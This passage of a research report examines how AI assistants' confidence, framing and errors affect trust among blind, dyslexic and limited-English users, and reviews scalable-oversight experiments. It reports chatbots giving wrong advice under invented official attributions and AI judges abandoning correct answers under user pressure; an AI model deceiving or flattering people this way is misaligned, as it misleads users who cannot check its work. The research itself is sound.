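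HHS proposed the requirement in 2022. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the department accepted that machine translation had become more accurate but held that mistakes could still have serious consequences. Translation systems have improved since then, which weakens any argument based on their average error rate but does less to address the concern about rare errors that neither the sender nor the patient can see.

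The requirement was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. Section 92.201 is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register notice (2026), which confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that HHS removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act in July 2026, but those regulations are separate.

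The organisation has the duty to check the translation, so the patient doesn't have to judge it. But the rule does not cover a patient who uses an assistant at home to translate an English letter, or a landlord who sends a translated notice. It can also be hard to follow at short notice. One family doctor told Deng and colleagues about waiting on hold for 15 minutes at six in the morning for an interpreter of a rarer language, then using Google Translate "out of sheer desperation". A backtranslation might have caught a dangerous mistake there, but it would not satisfy the rule for a critical written text, because a doctor who cannot read the translation is not a qualified translator.

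## Matching the user's trust to the assistant's reliability

A doctor who uses Google Translate because no interpreter will answer has to decide how much to trust it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The two usually go together, but the doctor may distrust the translation and use it anyway because there is nothing else.

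Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust tends to cause over-reliance, and too little under-reliance. Lee and See add that trust should have good *resolution*, meaning it differs clearly between reliable and unreliable machines. It should also be *specific* to the job and the moment. For example, a tenant who trusts an assistant to correct apostrophes has no reason yet to trust it on notice periods.

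### Why unseen errors leave trust too high

People learn to trust a machine largely by watching it work. In the experiments Lee and See review, operators' trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually once the machine worked properly again. A fault in one controller did not lower their trust in a similar but separate one. These reactions are sensible, but they depend on the operators seeing the fault.

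If an assistant makes an error in a share *e* of letters and the user notices a share *d* of those errors, the assistant's error rate will seem to the user to be *e* × *d*. Suppose *e* is 2%. A user who notices 90% of errors sees an error in 1.8% of letters, which is close to the true rate. A user who notices 10% sees an error in only 0.2%. If each sends 100 letters, an average of two will contain an error, but the second user has an 82% chance of noticing no errors, compared with 16% for the first.

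Resolution gets worse too. If a worse assistant gets 10% of letters wrong, the real difference between the two is 8 percentage points, but the second user sees a difference of 0.8 points. Trust also becomes specific in the wrong way, because some errors are easier to see than others. The man whose rewritten email mentioned a patio learned to watch for invented facts about his own life, but not for lost hedges.

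Lee and See report that people may monitor a machine less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. They also report that people with little confidence in their own ability are more inclined to hand control to the machine. That may well apply to someone who has struggled with spelling since childhood.

A user who cannot judge an assistant by its results has to go by other things, such as its purpose, its reputation or an understanding of how it works. Reputation can outweigh experience. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated a warning system's false-alarm rate counteracted the cry wolf effect on people's response times. The user can also go by how confident the assistant sounds.

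### What the model computes, what it says and what people hear

An assistant reading a blurred medicine label might assign a 55% probability to "6 mg", write "The dose is 6 mg", and leave the user 95% sure. These are three different kinds of confidence. *Internal confidence* is the probability the model assigns to its answer, *expressed confidence* is how certain its words sound when taken literally, and *perceived confidence* is how certain the user understands them to be.

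*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Native English speakers in the United States then read the questions and the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Across the two main experiments, a total of 301 people judged 40 answers each.

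One way to measure resolution is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see which has the higher confidence. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

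People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This is less surprising, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, so anyone expecting their usual performance would have been too optimistic. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

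In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and that phrase. People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although length did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. The resolution figure was 54% for long explanations and 57% for phrase-only explanations, which is no real difference. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with about 9 for the phrase-only ones. A slow reader would spend far more time on a long explanation and might gain only unjustified confidence.

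Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the judgements in which the two matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. People mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that the dose is uncertain helps a patient who can ring a pharmacist much more than one who can only guess.

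### Reading hedges in a second language

Everyone in that experiment read hedges in their first language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether the same person reacts differently in two languages. They recruited 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". For each question, the participant chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

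The table shows how often people relied on strongly worded replies, and how often GPT-4o's strongly worded replies were wrong in a separate test. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how often someone would rely on a wrong answer.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
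| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column covers only strongly worded answers and combines geography questions with exam questions from many subjects, so the comparison between languages is more useful than the exact figures.

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak ones such as "I think". People relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, even though the extra hedging should have made them more careful. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them.

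The Japanese speakers took English hedges more seriously than Japanese ones, but all the participants reported advanced skills in both languages. A beginner who is used to people hedging out of politeness might not make that adjustment, and could read "I think the deadline is Friday" as a polite way of saying that it is Friday. The experiment did not test this.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) provides a dataset of 560 expressions of confidence, written by GPT-5 mini in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. For each expression, 7 to 10 native speakers estimated the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi, so even native speakers interpret an expression of confidence as a range of probabilities.

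The languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the most doubtful expressions than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers heard less in the most certain ones. Some of this may come from how GPT-5 mini wrote in each language. Japanese speakers heard less certainty here but relied more on Japanese answers in the other experiment. These results are compatible because people can notice an AI's doubt and still act on its answer. Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI seemed, while Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would act on its answer.

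Learners probably vary more than these ranges suggest. Terranova and colleagues removed raters whose range went above 60% for an expression of low certainty or below 40% for one of high certainty. This is a reasonable guard against careless answers, but it would also remove someone who misunderstood the phrase, as a learner might.

Percentages would avoid the ambiguity of words like "probably", but models seem to be bad at choosing them. When models answered multiple-choice questions, the percentages they stated matched their accuracy less well than their internal probabilities, their consistency over repeated attempts, or their hedges did. All these measures also worked better in English than in the other languages tested. It may be safer for the assistant to say what it is unsure of. A user who is told "I cannot read the last number. Please ask the pharmacist" knows what to do next and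 doesn't have to judge how much doubt "probably" expresses.

### A friendly voice and an official one

The voice an assistant uses to give advice can matter more than its hedges. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) reports a study of 61 community health workers, known as ASHAs, in rural Rajasthan, India. These women typically have a high-school education and support mothers and newborns in their own communities. None had used a chatbot based on a language model. Each looked at four mock WhatsApp exchanges in Hindi and said whether she would follow the chatbot's advice, which was wrong about half the time.

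The workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones on questions their training clearly answered, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. On questions that set official advice against local realities, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth, they followed 85.5% of correct answers and 61.7% of incorrect ones.

The chatbot gave its advice in one of four voices. It either stated the advice neutrally, cited what most ASHAs in the area do, described what a fellow ASHA had done, or cited health department guidelines. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows how often workers preferred each voice when comparing it with another.

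| Voice | Clear cases: correct advice followed | Clear cases: wrong advice followed | Difficult cases: correct advice followed | Difficult cases: wrong advice followed | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 15 | 22 of 61 |
| Most ASHAs | 13 of 15 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 12 of 15 | 36 of 61 |
| Fellow ASHA | 9 of 12 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 53 of 61 |
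| Health department | 19 of 21 | 1 of 11 | 16 of 18 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 61 |

The workers liked the fellow ASHA's voice best and followed its wrong advice in 34 of 36 cases. They liked the health department's voice least and followed its wrong advice in only 2 of 25 cases, yet they did not reject more of its good advice. A developer who chose the voice that users said they preferred would have picked the one that misled them most.

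In interviews, workers described the friendly voice as a quick nod from a colleague. The chatbot told one worker that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard this and was confused, but she accepted it because the chatbot added that another ASHA from her health centre had given the same advice. The official voice made some workers slow down. One already knew the right answer, compared it with the formal reply, and found the mistake.

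That explanation limits how far the result applies. The workers had an average of 15 years' experience, so they could often compare the advice with what they already knew. An official voice could instead increase over-reliance in a person who knows nothing about the subject. The wrong answers also attributed invented rules to a real department, which no honest assistant should do.

The differences between voices are large, but each is based on only 11 to 21 answers. Wadhwa and colleagues report identical regression results for the clear and difficult cases, which suggests that the results come from one pooled analysis rather than two separate confirmations. Participants saw fixed pictures of the exchanges, so they could not ask the chatbot a follow-up question.

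### How blind users look for errors

Blind users often have less to compare an answer with than the health workers did. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives examples of errors in AI descriptions, such as "8mg" for "6mg" or shampoo for a cleaning product. In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind published the predictions of 32 experts, who expected AI picture descriptions to contain mistakes that would not be obvious to users. The foundation's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), a report on a national survey of people with and without disabilities, lists over-reliance on inaccurate systems among the risks of AI. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes research in which AI systems often gave no sign that they were guessing.

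Users have found ways to decide when to trust an AI's answer. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people. One took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the answer if it stayed the same. Another scanned a tin's barcode and then checked whether the AI also described the tin as beans. When the AI behaved oddly with money or a document, a third gave up on it and called a human volunteer.

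Even when these users noticed an error, they often blamed themselves. One said "garbage in, garbage out" and listed possible faults in their photograph, such as bad lighting or the wrong distance. Sometimes the photograph is at fault. But if a user notices 10% of errors and blames the photograph for half of those, they hold only 5% of the errors against the assistant. Sakib and colleagues recommend that assistants say when the picture is the problem. A user who hears "The label is out of focus" would know to take another photograph, and a user who hears no such warning could more easily suspect the model.

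Asking again is another common check. One interviewee liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and hear that, on a closer look, it was maroon. The change is a good reason to doubt the first answer, but it doesn't prove that the second is right. AI judges in Wu's experiment usually abandoned their earlier preferences under pressure, and a model that changes its answer whenever a user sounds doubtful will also abandon right answers. Asking "What colour is this shirt?" in a new conversation would put less pressure on the model. Even then, the wording can matter. Chen and colleagues found that Google's Gemini described some clothes as not really matching, but called them a fairly standard combination when asked whether they went well together.

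Repeated questions also take time. For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 exchanges between 11 blind people and Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. A typical conversation had three turns, and the longest had 21. The app's replies were more than ten times as long as the users' questions. The users wanted better ways to verify answers when the stakes were high.

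### Showing how descriptions vary

Chen and colleagues built a tool that automates some of this work. It asks three models to describe a photograph three times each, then combines the nine descriptions. Where they differ, it might describe a chair as "red, pink, or magenta" and show how many descriptions support each colour. It also gives a short summary of what the models agree on, what they disagree on and what only one of them mentions.

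Fifteen blind people tested the tool on nine photographs chosen to be difficult or open to interpretation. They got a single description for three photographs, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined version for the other three. They had up to four minutes per photograph to point out claims that seemed unreliable. The table gives the totals for claims of fact, not opinion.

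| Version | Unreliable claims correctly identified | Sound claims wrongly identified as unreliable | Average rating of reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

The combined version helped people find about five times as many unreliable claims as a single description did. False alarms also rose, but they made up a smaller share of the total (13% compared with 22%). This suggests people did not simply become suspicious of everything.

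However, the detection rate probably rose by less than these totals imply, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one. Chen and colleagues did not report how many unreliable claims each version contained, so readers cannot calculate the rate. The photographs were also unusually hard. With a clear photograph of a tin of beans, trivial differences between nine descriptions might lower trust for no good reason.

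When participants could see inconsistencies, they cited them for 94% to 96% of the claims they questioned. When they saw only one description, they most often cited a lack of detail. This is a poor clue, since a true description can be vaguer than an invented one.

### Why agreement can mislead

If two tools contradict each other, the user learns that at least one of them is wrong. The user learns less from agreement, especially if the tools tend to make the same mistakes.

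Suppose two tools each misread 100 labels in 1,000. If their errors are independent, they will both misread about 10 labels, and perhaps give the same wrong reading for 5 of them. They will both be right about 810. They agree on 815 labels, of which 5 are wrong, or 0.6%. But suppose both tools tend to misread the same blurred labels. They give the same wrong reading for 60 labels, and each misreads 40 more that the other gets right. They now agree on 920 labels, of which 60 are wrong, or 6.5%. Agreement has lowered the chance of error only from 10% to 6.5%, but a user who has compared the two readings may feel nearly certain.

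The second case may be closer to the truth. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models made errors together far more often than by chance, although they tested the models on judging answers, not reading labels. Two apps may even use the same model. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4o powered Be My AI, so someone who compared it with ChatGPT could have been asking the same model twice. Someone who takes several photographs varies the angle and the light but still relies on the same model.

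This also limits the combined descriptions. If all three models read "6 mg" as "8 mg", the summary will list the wrong dose under the points of agreement, where the user has least reason to question it. The barcode is a better check because it doesn't depend on reading the label, so it isn't affected by a blurred photograph that every model misreads.

### General and specific warnings

The easiest way to lower trust is a permanent notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this notice with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 adults in the United States. One group of 116 saw only the general notice, at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the reply. Some saw cards about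 the risks of AI in general, and others about the risks of using it for health. About half also read cards on how language models work and why this causes errors.

Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and rated their trust in AI for health information. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the general notice and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general (p = 0.021). Explaining how the models work may have lowered it slightly further, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.071).

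The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.97 with the general notice and 3.85 with the cards, not a significant difference. People who answered two test questions about AI correctly tended to feel more confident after reading the cards, while people who dislike analytical thinking felt less confident. These results come from 15 exploratory comparisons, so one or two could be due to chance. If they are real, detailed warnings help most when people already know something about AI.

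The experiment doesn't show whether the general notice has any effect, because every group had one. It also doesn't show that specific wording alone explains the difference. The cards appeared one at a time, with a five-second delay, and people had to rate and comment on them, so the cards received much more attention than a line at the bottom of the screen. The comparison between the two sets of cards is fairer, and it favours warnings about the task at hand. But reading a series of cards would be hard work for someone with dyslexia.

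The more basic gap is that Zhou, Tu and colleagues measured trust but not reliance. They did not ask people to accept or reject answers known to be right or wrong, so the lower ratings could mean less over-reliance, more under-reliance or both.

A more useful warning would name a weakness that the user can recognise when it matters, such as "I often misread numbers on curved bottles". Lee and See report that people can keep using a faulty machine if they know about the fault in advance, and that a small unpredictable fault damages trust more than a large constant one. A user who knows about this weakness can ask another person to read curved bottles and still use the assistant for flat boxes.

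### Less trust, or better-placed trust

A warning can reduce over-reliance just by making people reject more answers, right and wrong alike. Suppose 20 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a warning causes a user who had accepted them all to reject one in ten at random. The user avoids 2 wrong answers and loses 98 right ones. For a blind person, each of those 98 may mean calling a volunteer or going without the information. To be worth much, a method has to make people reject wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

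| Method | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that matches internal confidence | Probably lower, since people separated right answers from wrong ones better | Probably lower, for the same reason |
| Longer explanations | Probably higher | Probably lower, but only because people trust everything more |
| Fellow ASHA's voice, compared with neutral | Higher: 34 of 36 wrong answers followed, against 18 of 33 | No clear change: 4 of 28 right answers rejected, against 4 of 25 |
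| Health department's voice, compared with neutral | Lower: 2 of 25 wrong answers followed | No clear change: 4 of 39 right answers rejected |
| Combined descriptions | Probably lower | Possibly higher, with 13 false accusations against 5 |
| Asking again or comparing tools | Lower if the answers differ, but higher if the tools share an error | Higher if a right answer changes under pressure |
| Detailed risk cards | Unknown, though trust fell | Unknown, though lower trust could raise it |

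The official voice has the most striking figures, but its results depended on users who knew the subject. For people who don't, there is a stronger case for matching the wording to the model's internal confidence and for showing where descriptions differ, because both give the user information about the particular answer. Neither helps when a model is confidently wrong, or when several models are wrong in the same way.

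An assistant could also let people see some of its errors. A blind user could photograph tins whose contents they already know, and a tenant could ask for edits to a few practice letters and then hear which changes had altered the meaning. Research on other machines gives this some support. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who took over a monitoring task from an automatic system for ten minutes became substantially better at detecting its later failures. Practice would mislead people if the examples were easier than real life, since an assistant that reads twenty tins perfectly may still misread a crumpled medicine label.

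## Testing assistants with people who cannot check the answers

If an assistant's edit changes "might" to "will" and the tenant doesn't notice, the tenant can't report the mistake to the developer. The developer could have experts review the edits, but that would show only how often the assistant makes mistakes, not how many the tenant misses. A useful test needs the tenant to use the assistant and someone else to check the edits for mistakes.

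### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a test of this kind for a different reason. Cotra wanted to know how people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than any human, and suggested practising on models already better than some people at some tasks.

*Sandwiching* gets its name because the model is more capable than the people who supervise it but less capable than experts. The goal is for the supervisors to get expert-level work from the model without the experts' help. One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French, supervised by people who are fluent in one language and know little or nothing of the other. The nurse with the Chinese discharge instructions is in the same position.

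In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot that often got them wrong. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams, and others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read. Published answer keys took the place of experts.

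| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either did alone. This was encouraging at the time, but the figures for people come from only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth participant from each task who scored so well without help (84% and 89%) that they no longer counted as less able than the model. Unlike the tenant, participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

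On the exam questions, the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. When the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

### Why letters suit the method

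The participants in that experiment had no real use for the answers. A person with dyslexia or limited English who is writing to a landlord does need the help, and already has difficulty checking it, so researchers don't have to create that difficulty with a five-minute time limit.

Fluent readers can score the result, and they will probably still be able to as models improve. Few experts may be able to grade a strong enough model's work in medicine or programming, but an ordinary fluent reader will still be able to tell whether a letter says that the tenant has decided to leave.

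The scoring needs one change from Cotra's design. Researchers have to record the tenant's intention before the assistant edits anything, because the fluent reader sees only the letter.

Better models also make fewer errors for researchers to study. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, considered more than forty sets of test questions and rejected many, most often because models already answered nearly every question correctly. If an assistant changes the meaning of one letter in 200, a trial with 200 letters will contain about one such error, so researchers need to plant errors.

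### Help that makes people agree with the model

Later experiments have been less encouraging than the one in 2022. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model about an exam question were less likely to get it right. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answers for the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the finding does not prove this. But if this explanation is right, the method offers little to someone who has no knowledge to add, such as a person with a translation they cannot read.

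Recchia and colleagues then asked 192 people two-choice questions on subjects that few of them knew: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning GPT-3.5. The model's first answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better than the others when the model was wrong.

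One possible explanation is that seven minutes per question was too short. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone.

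Doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten further people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. The best two, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to be conclusive, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random, but the result is a reason to ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's. One of Bowman's participants had reached a similar conclusion, writing that asking for separate facts first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

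Shi and colleagues provide the largest test so far, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether a chatbot was lying or a robot's plan was dangerous, and others tested facts or reasoning. People worked either alone or with one of two AI assistants. Anthropic's Sonnet suggested three possible answers with a reason for each, while Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

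| Help | Right overall | Right where the helping model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet's errors), 36.2% (Gemini's errors) |
| Three suggestions from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

In every 1,000 questions, Sonnet alone got about 347 wrong. People without help answered 127 of those correctly, while people who saw Sonnet's suggestions answered about 71 correctly. On the 653 questions Sonnet got right, people with suggestions answered about 48 more correctly than people without help, which made up for most of the loss. Overall accuracy therefore barely changed, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would miss that people had become much worse at correcting the model.

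Offering a choice did not prevent this. On some of the questions about lying, Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three suggestions was right. In those cases, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, even though the list was in random order and did not mark Sonnet's top answer.

Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from differences between the participants. They also took the models' errors from separate runs, so the advice people saw may not always have contained the same mistake. However, the fall is large and appeared with both kinds of help.

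### Questions the user can answer

People alone had been right on more than a third of the model's errors because they had some knowledge of their own. The tenant also knows something about what the letter should say. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to draw out this kind of knowledge, although their users wanted websites rather than letters.

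A person who cannot program would struggle to check a long technical specification, so Zhou and colleagues' software splits the job into small parts and asks the user to select or rank options for each, such as what matters most to visitors. The user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The software adjusts its later questions to the answers, then writes the specification. The score is the share of the user's intended requirements that the specification meets.

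| Model | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is Gemini's improvement with structured questions over ordinary conversation, where it did worse than with no conversation. Compared with no conversation, structured questions produced gains of 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and 4% for Claude.

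These results support asking people about their intentions, but another language model played the user in all 37 cases. It had a full description of the intended website, so the goal was always clear. Zhou and colleagues hired only one real non-expert, for ten cases, and the score again rose as the person answered more questions. They also warn that the method can amplify an early misunderstanding, because later questions build on earlier answers.

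### People missing from these experiments

Abdulhai and colleagues admitted only native English speakers living in the United States to their essay trial, so that country and native language would not confound the results. Wen and colleagues also admitted only native speakers to the question-answering part of their experiment. This restriction makes a small experiment easier to interpret, but it excludes many of the people who most need help with English. Researchers could instead recruit both native and non-native speakers and randomise within each group.

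Other experiments exclude weak readers unintentionally. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants spent a median of 18 minutes on written instructions before starting, and the researchers replaced anyone who got more than three comprehension questions wrong. This is a sensible way to screen out people who click through without reading, but it also removes people who read carefully and still misunderstand. In the second study, 106 of the 110 people who described their English called it advanced, native or native-level, and 88 of the 107 who reported their education had a university degree.

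Testing fluent readers under a time limit, as Bowman and colleagues did with the stories, would be cheaper, but fluent readers in a hurry still have skills that the tenant may lack. Bowman's participants asked the model for a quotation, or noticed an unusual term such as "radium gun" in its reply, and then scanned the story for it. Someone who reads slowly would also find scanning hard. A time limit does not reduce vocabulary, so it is an even worse substitute for limited English. People who run out of time also know that they have not read everything, whereas the OECD's "surface" readers may not realise that they have misread.

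Simulated users cost less than human participants. When Zhou and colleagues used Claude and GPT-5 to simulate non-experts, neither model would answer "don't care" or "don't know". DeepSeek R1 did better, matching human answers 67.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% agreement between humans. But those answers were choices between website features, which are much easier to imitate than failing to notice a word. The designer of a simulated tenant has to decide how often it misses the word "will", and that rate is what the experiment is supposed to measure.

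Both substitutes help find faults in a trial before real participants arrive. For example, a simulated user can send hundreds of misspelt letters to test whether the software crashes. But neither substitute can show how often people with dyslexia, low literacy or limited English detect errors.

### A proposed trial

One untested proposal is to compare an ordinary edited letter with the same letter accompanied by spoken questions about intent.

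1. *Record the intention.* The participant says aloud what the letter should say. An interviewer asks standard questions, such as "Have you decided, or is it only possible?" and "Does it depend on anything?", then lists the commitments and reads them back for the participant to confirm.
2. *Take the draft.* The participant writes the letter with whatever tools they normally use, and the researchers keep a copy.
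3. *Edit it.* The assistant corrects the letter. The researchers then plant a change of meaning in some sentences and a harmless rewording in others. Everyone gets the result as text and as audio. Half the participants, chosen at random, also hear a question wherever the assistant's own check suspects a changed commitment.
4. *Let the writer decide.* The participant says whether to send the letter, change it or get help, points out anything they did not mean, and says how sure they are.
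5. *Have a fluent reader answer questions.* Someone who has not seen the draft or heard the recording reads the final letter and answers questions such as "Has the writer decided to leave?" One possible answer is "The letter does not say". The researchers compare the answers with the recorded commitments.

Testers have to record what people want before showing them an edit, because the edit can change what they think they want, as an invented Facebook post did for one LaMPost user.

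The researchers must not tell the assistant where the planted errors are, or its check will look better than it is. Without that information, the assistant will miss some errors and ask needless questions about harmless changes, as it would in ordinary use. The researchers should report flagged and unflagged errors separately, in case the questions make people less careful about the rest of the letter. They should copy the planted errors from changes that assistants have actually made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

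Each participant should stay in one group. Someone who has been asked five times whether they meant "might" or "will" would probably start looking for such changes, and would keep looking for them after switching groups.

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Commitments preserved (main outcome) | Share of the recorded commitments that the fluent reader finds in the final letter |
| Bad letters sent | Share of letters sent with a changed commitment |
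| Hits | Share of planted errors that the participant objects to |
| False alarms | Share of harmless rewordings that the participant objects to |
| Repairs | Share of hits after which the letter says what the participant meant |
| Calibration | How often letters that participants felt sure about were right |
| Effort | Time taken, tiredness and the number of people who give up |

The fluent reader should also answer the questions from some of the original drafts. If readers already understand the misspelt draft, an edit that might change its meaning may not be worthwhile, although the writer may still want correct spelling for appearances.

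Planted errors make the letters worse than usual, so the trial would not measure how often bad letters reach real landlords. To estimate that, researchers would need to measure the assistant's error rate on unaltered edits and combine it with the detection rate from the trial.

Scoring software can skew results by rejecting answers for their format. On one set of questions, Shi and colleagues' software expected answers in the form "1: TRUE" and discarded variations such as "1. TRUE". It discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone but only 0.08% from those Gemini had helped, because Gemini's interface controlled the format. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions. Participants who find writing hard would give many more answers in unexpected formats, so the trial should accept spoken answers and have a person review any the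 software cannot interpret.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

A reader who objects to every sentence will catch every planted error. Researchers can use *signal detection theory* to separate skill from this readiness to object. The theory assumes that each changed sentence gives the reader some feeling that something is wrong, and that this feeling is stronger on average for errors than for harmless changes. The reader objects when the feeling passes a personal threshold. A suspicious reader has a low threshold, while a skilled one feels a bigger difference between errors and harmless changes.

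The measure of skill is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.2) is about −0.84, *z*(0.4) is about −0.25 and *z*(0.7) is about 0.52. The table uses invented results for 10 planted errors and 10 harmless rewordings.

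| Condition | Hits | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edited letter | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.59 |
| With questions about intent | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.37 |
| With a general warning | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.52 |

The questions and the warning both raise hits from 4 to 7. With the questions, people object to no more harmless changes than before, so they have become better at telling harmful changes from harmless ones. The warning makes people object to more harmless changes as well, and *d′* is slightly lower than with no help.

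The formula doesn't work if someone scores 0 or 10 out of 10, because *z* is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *d′* also gives every error the same weight, so missing a change from "March" to "early March" counts as much as missing a decision to leave. Researchers should therefore report results for serious errors separately.

### How many people

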